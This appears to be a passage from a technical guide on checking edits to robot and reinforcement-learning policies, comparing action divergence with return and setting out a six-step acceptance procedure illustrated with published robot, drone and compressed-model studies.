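There is evidence that churn can do harm during training. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, added a penalty to several training methods. At each update, it discourages the network from changing its outputs on a second batch of states that the update isn't meant to affect. The table gives average final returns over six training runs with PPO, the training method that limits changes in probability ratios, on three simulated walking robots:

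| | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network four times wider | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
| The same, with the penalty | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |
| Network four times deeper | 2,778 | 3,489 | 2,846 |
| The same, with the penalty | 3,760 | 4,091 | 3,243 |

The gains were less uniform elsewhere. In an early comparison using networks of the usual size, results improved on two walking tasks and changed little on two others. On six maze tasks where the agent learned from fixed recordings, penalising changes in the policy raised the average score on five and lowered it slightly on the sixth. Not every way of slowing the changes helps. Halving the learning rate of another method, TD3, cut its return on Walker2d from 4,059 to 2,775.

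Tang and Berseth attribute the harm to errors that compound during training. An update shifts Q-values in states it wasn't meant to touch, and the next update learns from those shifted values. This compounding can't happen once the agent stops learning. Their results are therefore a reason for caution when training an agent further after an edit, but they don't show that changed actions lower the return of an agent whose weights stay fixed. In two of the methods they tested, the changed actions were on average slightly better than the old ones by the agent's own estimates, although those estimates were shifting too.

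### A corrected mistake that hardly changed the success rate

An edit can also make a large, deliberate change in its target states without a clear effect on the return. Abbas and Seraj report such a case for π0.5, the robot policy they also repaired for the cube task, on a task that required stacking three cubes. In every failed episode of the unedited policy on the development starts, the robot stacked two cubes, then either closed its empty gripper above the stack or pulled the top cube off again.

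The language model Claude Opus designed an edit to fix this fault. The edit turned one unit in the last layer of the policy's movement part into a detector for an empty gripper about to close above the stack, and made that unit hold the gripper open. Judged by actions, the edit worked as intended. On 32 development episodes, the number of plans in which the gripper closed on air at the stack fell from 73 to 5. In the offline check, the edit left the gripper command unchanged in every recorded decision set aside to test for side effects.

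Success on the 32 development episodes rose only from 16 to 17. On 64 new starts, it rose from 35 to 39, with 17 failures becoming successes and 13 successes becoming failures ($p=0.585$). The robot still had trouble placing the third cube. The unedited policy reached that cube in 24 development episodes and completed the stack in 16 of those. The edited policy reached it in 27 and completed the stack in 17. At the unedited policy's completion rate of two thirds, reaching the third cube in all 32 episodes would produce only about 21 complete stacks.

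A better decision adds little to the return if the agent usually fails at the next step. If someone later improves how the robot places objects, keeping the gripper open above the stack will add more to the return than it does now. An edit that adds nothing to the return today may therefore be one of two changes needed to raise it.

The test was also too small to rule out an effect from the edit. The 95% interval for the change in success rate runs from about −10 to +23 percentage points, which includes both a serious loss and a useful gain.

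A second edit from the same study changed the robot's behaviour even more visibly. The robot had to put a mustard bottle in the left of two bins, but before the edit it carried the bottle left in only 13 of 32 episodes and right in 14. The edit strengthened the effect of the word "left", and the robot then carried the bottle left in 30 of 32. But the bottle kept slipping out of the gripper on the way, and success on new starts went from 8 to 11 out of 64 ($p=0.61$).

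### Equal scores with different answers

In these cases, the return did not reflect an improvement. Damage can also leave the return unchanged, because repairs and regressions cancel out in an average. Compressed language models provide the best data on this, because researchers can test them on thousands of separate questions and compare the answers one by one.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with the originals on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers *flipped* from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of flip roughly balanced because the models were less sure of their wrong answers, which therefore changed more easily. When the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was stored in 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones changed, some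 of the latter to the right option.

Equal accuracy puts only a loose limit on such changes. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models each answer a share $\alpha$ of questions correctly, the share that both answer correctly can be anything from $\max(0,\,2\alpha-1)$ to $\alpha$. At 60% accuracy, the overlap can be as low as 20%. Likewise, if the old and edited parcel robots both deliver 85% of their parcels, they might succeed on exactly the same ones, or up to 30% of deliveries might end differently.

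*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) also measured how many decisions change without compression. It tested models that pick one answer from a fixed list, such as what a bank's customer wants. Over 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 of its decisions had become worse and about as many had become better. These changes were more than noise, because on a subset of 2,400 decisions, restarting the original model in the same software changed none, while compression changed 84. Other changes that left the weights alone, such as running the model in different software, affected under 1% of decisions.

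These models give one answer and stop, so Dutta and colleagues tested longer texts with 80 two-part conversations, which another language model, GPT-4, scored out of ten. The 4-bit Llama 2 fell from 7.43 to 7.02, although its accuracy on a multiple-choice exam was within a point of the original's. Dutta and colleagues also read the answers and found that the 4-bit model had ignored some instructions, such as to begin a story with a given sentence. The evidence is limited because some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attributed to noise in GPT-4's scoring.

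### Damage the return cannot show

Paired episodes can reveal regressions that cancel in an average, but even a perfect test of the return can miss three kinds of change.

The first is a change in behaviour that the reward doesn't count, such as the parcel robot no longer slowing down near people. Abbas and Seraj found a possible example when they tried their cube edit on a different task, picking up a pair of glasses. Successes rose from 22 to 44 out of 64, but successful episodes took 224 steps on average instead of 158, which the success rate doesn't measure. The edit may have slowed the robot down, or the newly successful episodes may have been the difficult ones. Comparing only the starts where both versions succeeded would help separate these explanations.

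Comparing returns can also miss changes in rare states. Suppose a fire door stands open on one delivery in 10,000, and an edit makes the robot drive through it and set off the alarm. A test with 128 paired episodes has about a 1% chance of including an open fire door. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 deliveries. Even then, if every such delivery failed, the success rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. In an offline check, the editor can add a recording of the open door to the test states, compare the two agents' actions there, and report the result separately from the average.

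The task may also change after the edit. Schaul and colleagues define a policy's *null space* as the set of policies that have the same value in every state. It can be large, since an agent may have several equally good routes or be in states where its actions have no effect. But whether two policies have equal values depends on the reward. Suppose an edit raises the share of a robot's deliveries through the north corridor from 10% to 90%, and the south corridor is just as quick. The return stays the same. If the company later turns the north corridor into a quiet area and deducts 0.2 for each trip through it, the old robot's average return falls by 0.02 and the edited robot's by 0.18. Retraining for the new reward could remove the difference, but without it the edited robot would keep the larger loss.

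### The reply that most differences don't matter

Someone who judges edits by their results can answer that these cases are exceptions. Healthy agents constantly change which actions they choose, some Atari agents keep most of their score with many of their decisions replaced, and most of the answers that changed were only narrowly preferred before. Dutta and colleagues themselves describe flips as only a warning, which may or may not lead to visibly worse results.

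The claim about close calls has good support. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) examined compressed reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. It reports that in 89–100% of the comparisons that flipped, the original model's preference was less than twice the typical error from compression. This is roughly what one would expect from random errors, which rarely overturn a clear preference. But an edit, unlike a random error, pushes the agent in a chosen direction and can overturn a firm preference in a state that happens to resemble the target. Even under compression, the pattern was weaker for language models acting as judges. In one of them, 37.6% of verdicts flipped, compared with the 23.6% expected from random errors.

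A decision between nearly equal options can also have large consequences, and the number of changed decisions is a poor guide to their effect. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions where the top word changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. One number can therefore often be estimated from the other, though Felicio warns that this needs checking for fine-tuned models. Neither number determined the loss in accuracy. In one model, two ways of removing weights changed nearly the same share of words on a set of maths problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

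The reply is probably right about most changed actions, but it doesn't show whether a particular edit is safe. Suppose the parcel robot's edit for glass doors leaves the delivery rate unchanged but alters 30 of 600 recorded decisions away from any door. If about 30 decisions also change when the editor repeats the check on the unedited robot, the difference is noise. If none change, the editor can measure the Q-gap in each of the 30 states by trying both actions in a simulator, which takes 6,000 partial episodes at 100 runs per action. Gaps close to zero would support the reply for deliveries, provided the unedited robot's later behaviour is a fair guide to the edited robot's.

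The features that the 30 states share are also evidence. If people appear in 5% of the recorded states, they should appear in one or two of the 30 by chance. If they appear in 20, the edit has changed how the robot behaves around people, and someone should compare the old and new actions in those states even if the robot still delivers every parcel.

A possible change of task takes less work to examine. The editor can rescore the recorded paired episodes under other rewards, such as one that penalizes noise or trips through the north corridor. This needs no new runs if the logs contain the states and actions. It covers only rewards that someone has thought of and states that came up in the test. For other rewards and states, the best evidence that an edit did no harm is that the robot still acts as it did before.

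## Deciding whether to accept an edit

An editor needs to compare both actions and returns, because each comparison can miss damage that the other reveals. It makes sense to write down the standard for accepting the edit before running any tests, since someone who has already seen the results can usually find a reason why the edit passed. Offline checks are best run before paired closed-loop episodes, because a few minutes of replay might rule out an edit that would otherwise take hundreds of episodes to test.

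### Step 1: write down the target and the limits

Before looking at any results, the editor lists the target states, the intended action in those states and everything that must not change. For the parcel robot's edit, the target states might be those within two metres of a closed glass door. The editor might require that deliveries on other routes fall by no more than 2 percentage points and that the robot move no faster near people than before.

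This step catches edits that reach their goal but make something else worse. Das and colleagues tested a restricted version of their activation edit, which could add to features but not rescale them. The drones held formation almost as well with the restricted edit as with the full one, with errors of 0.096 and 0.086, compared with 0.280 without editing. But the share of episodes without a collision fell from 99.5% to 76.4%, while the full edit kept it at 98.5%. In the camera-avoidance task, the restricted edit cut exposure by 65%, but the collision-free share fell from 99.1% to 45.8%. Someone who measured only formation or exposure would have missed the increase in collisions and accepted the restricted edit.

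The limits have to allow for chance. Abbas and Seraj gave the language model Claude Opus a stacking task with a fixed pass mark: more successes than the unedited policy's 12 out of 32, and at most two regressions. Its first edit reached 16 successes but had four regressions, so it failed. Yet if 30% of pairs end differently when rerun without any edit, an edit that does nothing will produce about five regressions in 32 pairs. A fairer limit would be relative to the number of regressions in a rerun of the unedited agent.

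*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) uses a similar rule for robot policies that an AI agent revises repeatedly. If a new version does worse than the best earlier one by more than a set margin, the next revision starts from that earlier version. This happened after 18% of revisions overall, but after 37% on a syringe-packing task where the margin was small relative to the number of trials. Some of those drops in performance were probably real, but when the margin is tight, chance alone can also trigger a return to the earlier version.

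### Step 2: collect test states from four sources

States from the old agent's logs can be used to check whether the edit preserved its usual behaviour. The edited agent's runs add situations that only it gets into, which Jia's offline checks didn't include. Critical states should get extra tests because one wrong decision there can determine the outcome. Rare hazards, such as an open fire door, usually have to come from a hand-made set. The editor should report the four results separately, because a pooled average would mostly reflect the largest set.

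If the agents' actions differ only in states from the edited agent's runs, this suggests that the logs are missing some situations the edited agent encounters. An action difference found only in the hazard set may never affect the measured return.

An edit is most likely to spill over into states that resemble its target. For the edit that stopped a robot from closing its empty gripper above a stack of cubes, Claude Opus contrasted 30 decisions that should change with 62 that should stay the same, including grasps at table height and moments when the robot was holding a cube over the stack. For the parcel robot, the decisions to preserve might include those it makes around open glass doors, windows and mirrors. States used to build the edit don't belong in the test, because good results on them are expected.

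### Step 3: compare the actions beside two controls

One control is to rerun the unedited agent on the same states. Zhang, Wang and Lin reran the original π0.5 policy on 16 recorded inputs and got identical planned movements every time, so any difference after the edit had to come from the edit. If the rerun differs from the original run as much as the edited agent does, the check has found no effect.

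The other control is a random edit of equal size. Abbas and Seraj built one by keeping the singular values of each layer's weight change, which set how strongly the change acts along each of its main directions, and randomizing the directions. If a random edit corrects the fault as often as the real one, the editor's explanation of the fault is probably wrong. If the real edit disturbs other states more than the random one does, it is less selective than its size suggests.

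Edits to activations may need a further control, because the components added to make them can also change the agent. Das and colleagues ran their drones with the extra network in place but no edit. The formation error was 0.284 instead of 0.280, and the collision-free share was 99.1% instead of 99.5%, so the network itself had almost no effect.

Breaking the change down by stage of the task also helps. Coelho and Solowjow (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, had Claude Opus 5.5 correct recurring faults in versions of π0.5 by rewriting the connections of two neurons that were almost never active. One robot often closed its gripper beside an object instead of around it. The edit for this fault changed the joint commands 2.4 to 3.5 times as much near the object as in other stages. This pattern is right for a grasping fault, but the commands still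 changed in the other stages, and only a closed-loop test can show whether those changes matter.

### Step 4: inspect the largest changes

The editor sorts the states by divergence and estimates the Q-gap in each of the top ones. This identifies a disastrous decision even when the average looks good, because the state where it occurs has a Q-gap close to the whole return.

*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a way to find states where two agents with Q-values disagree. Each agent takes a turn choosing the actions, while the program records the states where the other would have acted differently. Both take a turn because each may reach states that the other never does. The program then uses both agents' Q-values to rank the disagreements by importance.

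If there is no critic, the estimates can come from running the policy onward from saved states. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AeroRSI* for a policy that flies a simulated drone to a described target. From a state shortly before a failure, they tried several actions and let the current policy fly on after each one. They scored each continuation by its progress towards the target in metres, subtracting 100 for a failure such as a collision and adding 20 for a successful landing.

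They let these flights continue past the point of the original failure. When they scored actions after only two steps and trained the policy on the best-scoring ones, the policy crashed on 33.7% of test routes, compared with 29.5% when they used the longer flights. In one case, a sharp turn left the drone 6 m behind where the alternative actions took it, but the alternatives then led it into a palm tree.

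The result also depends on which policy continues after the action. The actions at which the original policy had failed led to an acceptable flight in 27% of cases when the original policy kept flying, but in 57% when the next version took over. Continuing with the old agent gives the Q-gap as defined earlier. If an editor also wants to know whether the edited agent can handle the results of its own actions, that agent has to continue as well.

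### Step 5: run paired episodes on unseen starts

The editor now freezes the edit and runs both agents from starts that were not used to design it. This catches improvements that exist only on the practice starts and harm that the offline check missed. Abbas and Seraj gave seven separate Claude Opus editors one task each. Three submitted edits that had done better in practice, and four submitted the unedited policy. On 64 unseen starts, only one of the three edits improved performance significantly. The edit for picking up a pair of glasses had raised successes from 12 to 18 out of 32 in practice, but its rise from 18 to 27 out of 64 in the final test could have been due to chance ($p=0.12$).

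Zhang, Wang and Lin computed a code from each instruction's identifier and used whether it was odd or even to separate practice from final tests, so that no person chose the test cases. They also disclosed an earlier test on 200 of the final test instructions, in which the gain was not significant.

The pairs need checking for mismatched starting scenes, which a large difference between a pair's first images would reveal. In one of Abbas and Seraj's comparisons, 12 of 14 test runs started their second half from different scenes because of how the software scheduled them. Repeating the analysis with only the unaffected pairs gave the same conclusions.

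Coelho and Solowjow set a pass mark in advance and tested each frozen edit on new scenes. Three edits clearly helped:

| Task | New scenes | Success before | Success after | Repairs | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects in a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |

Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference. Reversing the edits gave stronger evidence that they worked for the intended reason. The bell edit lowers a gripper that has stopped above the bell. The reversed edit lifted the gripper, and successes on the first 100 scenes fell from 91 to 64.

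The 37 regressions in the basket task, 11% of the old successes, are harder to interpret because only a rerun of the unedited policy could show how many happened by chance. Another edit lowered the robot's approach to a can as designed, but success rose only from 38% to 41%, a change that was not statistically significant.

### Step 6: decide

The action change counts as small if it is close to the action change in the rerun. The return counts as preserved only if the whole interval for its change lies within the margin from step 1. If the interval is too wide to tell, the editor needs more episodes before deciding.

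| Action change outside the target states | Return | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Kept | The edit stayed local, or the tests missed a rare state | Check the hazards again and confirm that the fault is gone |
| Small | Lost | A wrong action in a critical state, small errors that add up, or states missing from the logs | Let the old agent make single decisions in the edited agent's episodes, and compare the two on the edited agent's own states |
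| Large | Kept | Choices between equally good actions, regressions that repairs cancel out, or a change that the reward doesn't count | Measure the Q-gaps, compare repairs and regressions with a rerun, and look for what the changed states have in common |
| Large | Lost | The edit reaches far beyond its target | Reject it, then try a weaker or more selective version |

An edit is acceptable if it corrects the fault, maintains the return, makes no hazard worse and leaves no large change unexplained. Some cases will still be close. Wu and colleagues retrained their drone policy in three rounds, each correcting the failures of the last. The third round raised success from 66.0% to 67.5%, a difference within random variation. Collisions fell from 21.3% to 19.1% of routes, but timeouts rose from 5.0% to 6.8%. Whether to keep that round depends on how much worse a collision is than a timeout, which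 is easier to judge fairly before seeing the results.

A rejected edit should not lead to endless new attempts, since each one is another chance to pass by luck. In the stacking task, a second version of the edit at half strength did no better than the unedited policy. Claude Opus judged that a third attempt would be little better than a gamble, so it stopped and kept the original weights.

Once an edit is accepted, later edits must also preserve the behavior it added. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a robot system that checks each new policy on the skills that earlier updates added, and restores the old policy if the new one fails. The system then corrects its stored advice, because notes about the rejected policy would be misleading.

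### Without a simulator, a critic or a complete reward

Without a simulator, the closed-loop test has to run on the real system, so the offline checks should be thorough. The editor can then run both agents from the same marked starting positions, alternate which goes first, and begin where a failure would do little damage. With 20 pairs of runs, if the two agents' outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs, the test can detect only a change of about 34 percentage points or more. That may be enough to confirm a large repair, but it cannot rule out considerable harm.

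One way to limit the risk is to use the new policy only for the skills it is meant to improve. For those skills, the robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* tries the new policy first and falls back on the old one or a scripted movement if necessary.

If the editor has a simulator but no critic, the continuations from step 4 are enough to measure Q-gaps. An editor who has neither can't measure them and should treat every large action change at a likely critical moment, such as a grasp or a release, as harmful until someone has looked at it.

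When the reward omits something that matters, the editor has to measure it separately and give it its own limit. The drones in *AeroRSI* learned to avoid obstacles partly by climbing over them, and their median peak altitude rose from 10 m to 36 m, which the success rate doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues retested the original and final policies on 999 routes with the altitude capped at 15 m above the start. The final policy's advantage was still 13.2 percentage points, compared with 16.2 without the cap, so most of the gain didn't require the extra height. If high flights are illegal or the neighbours object to them, the edit should be rejected however much it improves the success rate.

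### Divergence for making an edit, return for accepting it

Divergence is more useful while making an edit than while judging it. It takes one pass through each network per state, and it is differentiable, which means that the editor can calculate how a small change to each weight would raise or lower it. The return takes whole episodes to measure, and a single episode gives little indication of which weights to change. A training method can therefore correct the fault while penalising divergence elsewhere:

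$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\,\in\,\text{target}}\left[\text{error}(s)\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\,\notin\,\text{target}}\left[D(s)\right]$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For policies like π0.5, whose action probabilities are not available, *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) replaces $D$ with the squared difference between the old and new networks' adjustments at each step.

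*AeroRSI* holds the drone policy to its own previous actions wherever no repair is needed. If $c$ is the repaired action and $\hat a$ is the old policy's top action, the training loss is essentially

$$0.8\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{repairs}}\left[-\ln\pi'(c|s)\right]+0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other states}}\left[-\ln\pi'(\hat a|s)\right]$$

The second expectation is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, if the old policy always takes its top action. It covers 1,990 states from successful flights, including early flight, the approach and the landing.

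Success in the first round was almost the same without this safeguard term (57.5%) as with it (57.6%), so the success rate alone would have made the term seem useless. But leaving it out raised collisions from 29.5% to 32.0% of routes. It also raised the share of actions that were turns from 15.8% to 19.6%, because 30% of the repairs were turns and the drone began to turn more during the rest of the flight too.

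#### Evidence for and against the penalty

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that divergence is a good guide during training. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on a new task and measured how much the models forgot of their old tasks. A curve based on the KL divergence from the original model explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. They measured the divergence only on the *new* task, so the method needs no data from the old ones. If two edits correct a fault equally well, it is therefore reasonable to test the one with the smaller divergence first.

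*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and loss on other tasks. Some models that diverged more forgot less. This relationship can help in choosing between candidates, but it is too loose to set a divergence limit below which an edit is safe.

Experiments without safeguards often fail. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training in an earlier project, Video PreTraining, collapsed after initial progress once the researchers removed the KL penalty. Training on old data can serve the same purpose as the penalty. In *RECALL* (2026), robot policies trained only on new demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes forgot much of what they could do before, but mixing in the old data preserved those abilities.

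The penalty can also hurt performance. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a navigation policy did better without it, probably because the policy had to adapt to arrangements of obstacles that were rare in its original data. The training still limited each update and kept most of the network frozen, so the result does not support removing all constraints.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRL-VLA* that penalising divergence on every state also limits what the agent can learn on the new task. This is a reason to leave an edit's target states out of the penalty. Once an editor has minimised divergence on a set of states, low divergence on those states is no longer independent evidence that the edit stayed local, so the acceptance test needs to measure divergence on different states as well as the return.

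### REDIRECT as a worked example

*REDIRECT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both action changes and results, in simulation and on a real robot arm, for a method that corrects bad habits a robot has picked up from flawed demonstrations. In each simulated task, the original policy had learned from 100 normal demonstrations and 30 in which the robot grasped, pushed or placed a cube 5–6 cm off.

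REDIRECT looks for the moment when a flawed demonstration departs from the normal ones. It keeps what the robot saw around that moment but replaces the actions that follow with those from a similar normal demonstration. It then trains the policy on these corrected examples, using 1% of the computation of full training. The target states are those within five frames of the departure. The search located 74.4% of the departures to within five frames, so it misplaced the target in about a quarter of the flawed demonstrations.

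Three safeguards protect the rest of the behaviour. Every update includes practice on normal demonstrations. REDIRECT also rescales the edit's gradient $g_e$, the direction in which the corrected examples push the weights, to 0.32 times the length of the gradient $g_r$ from the normal ones. Finally, it removes any part of $g_e$ that works against $g_r$:

$$g=g_r+g_e-\frac{\min(g_e\cdot g_r,\,0)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

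If the two gradients don't conflict, the last term is zero. The old behaviour may still change, because the optimiser modifies the step again before applying it.

#### Results in simulation

The final test used 100 unseen starts for each of three tasks and three separately trained policies per task:

| | Success | Repair rate | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 68.2% | | |
| Edit alone | 39.0% | 33.4% | 58.6% |
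| Edit with practice on normal demonstrations | 86.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| Full REDIRECT | 90.3% | 81.2% | 5.0% |
| Full REDIRECT, but at random moments | 81.3% | 59.6% | 9.7% |

The edit alone repaired a third of the failures and broke more than half of the successes. Adding training on normal demonstrations produced most of the improvement. The other two safeguards added 4.3 points, but that gain is less certain because the success rate had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across training runs. Correcting random moments instead of the detected ones still raised success by 13 points, so only part of the gain depended on finding the fault. Full retraining on the normal demonstrations alone reached a 93.1% success rate.

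Here the action measure agreed with the return. On 90 normal episodes set aside for testing, the full method had a lower average action error than the edit alone in all three tasks: 0.138 versus 0.233 for picking up a cube, 0.120 versus 0.222 for pushing it and 0.159 versus 0.188 for stacking. This compares two edits, so it doesn't show how far either moved from the original policy.

A harder version of the stacking task mixed three kinds of flaw. Ordinary fine-tuning on normal demonstrations repaired 41% of the failures but broke 20% of the successes, so the success rate rose only from 63.3% to 66.0%. REDIRECT raised it to 81.0%, but with a regression rate of 12.7%, part of which may be due to chance.

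#### Results on the real arm

On the real arm, the smallest change was not the best repair. The task was to put one cup inside another, and the fault was an unsteady release that could tip the cup over. The table gives the average change in the actions as a percentage of their normal range:

| | Change near the fault | Change after release | Trials passed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | | | 5 |
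| Fine-tuning on normal demonstrations | 1.36% | 1.42% | 9 |
| Training against the flawed actions | 4.93% | 11.16% | 6 |
| REDIRECT | 7.44% | 3.05% | 18 |

An editor who chose the edit with the smallest change would have picked ordinary fine-tuning, which passed half as many trials as REDIRECT ($p=0.006$). Fine-tuning probably changed little because its training was unfinished. In the same task with π0.5, fine-tuning for four times as long raised passes from 2 to 15.

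Where the robot's actions changed is more informative than how much they changed. REDIRECT changed them 2.4 times as much near the fault as after release, while fine-tuning changed them about equally in both. Training against the flawed actions without giving the robot alternative actions changed its behavior more than twice as much after release as near the fault.

REDIRECT also increased the average error on normal demonstrations from 2.38% to 2.84%. A rule that forbade any increase would have rejected an edit that raised passes from 5 to 18.

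The 20 trials are good evidence that REDIRECT corrected the release, but not that the arm still handles other objects as before or stops when someone reaches for the cup. Before accepting the edit for everyday use, an editor would replay recordings of such situations through the original and edited policies, then run paired trials on the arm's other tasks.
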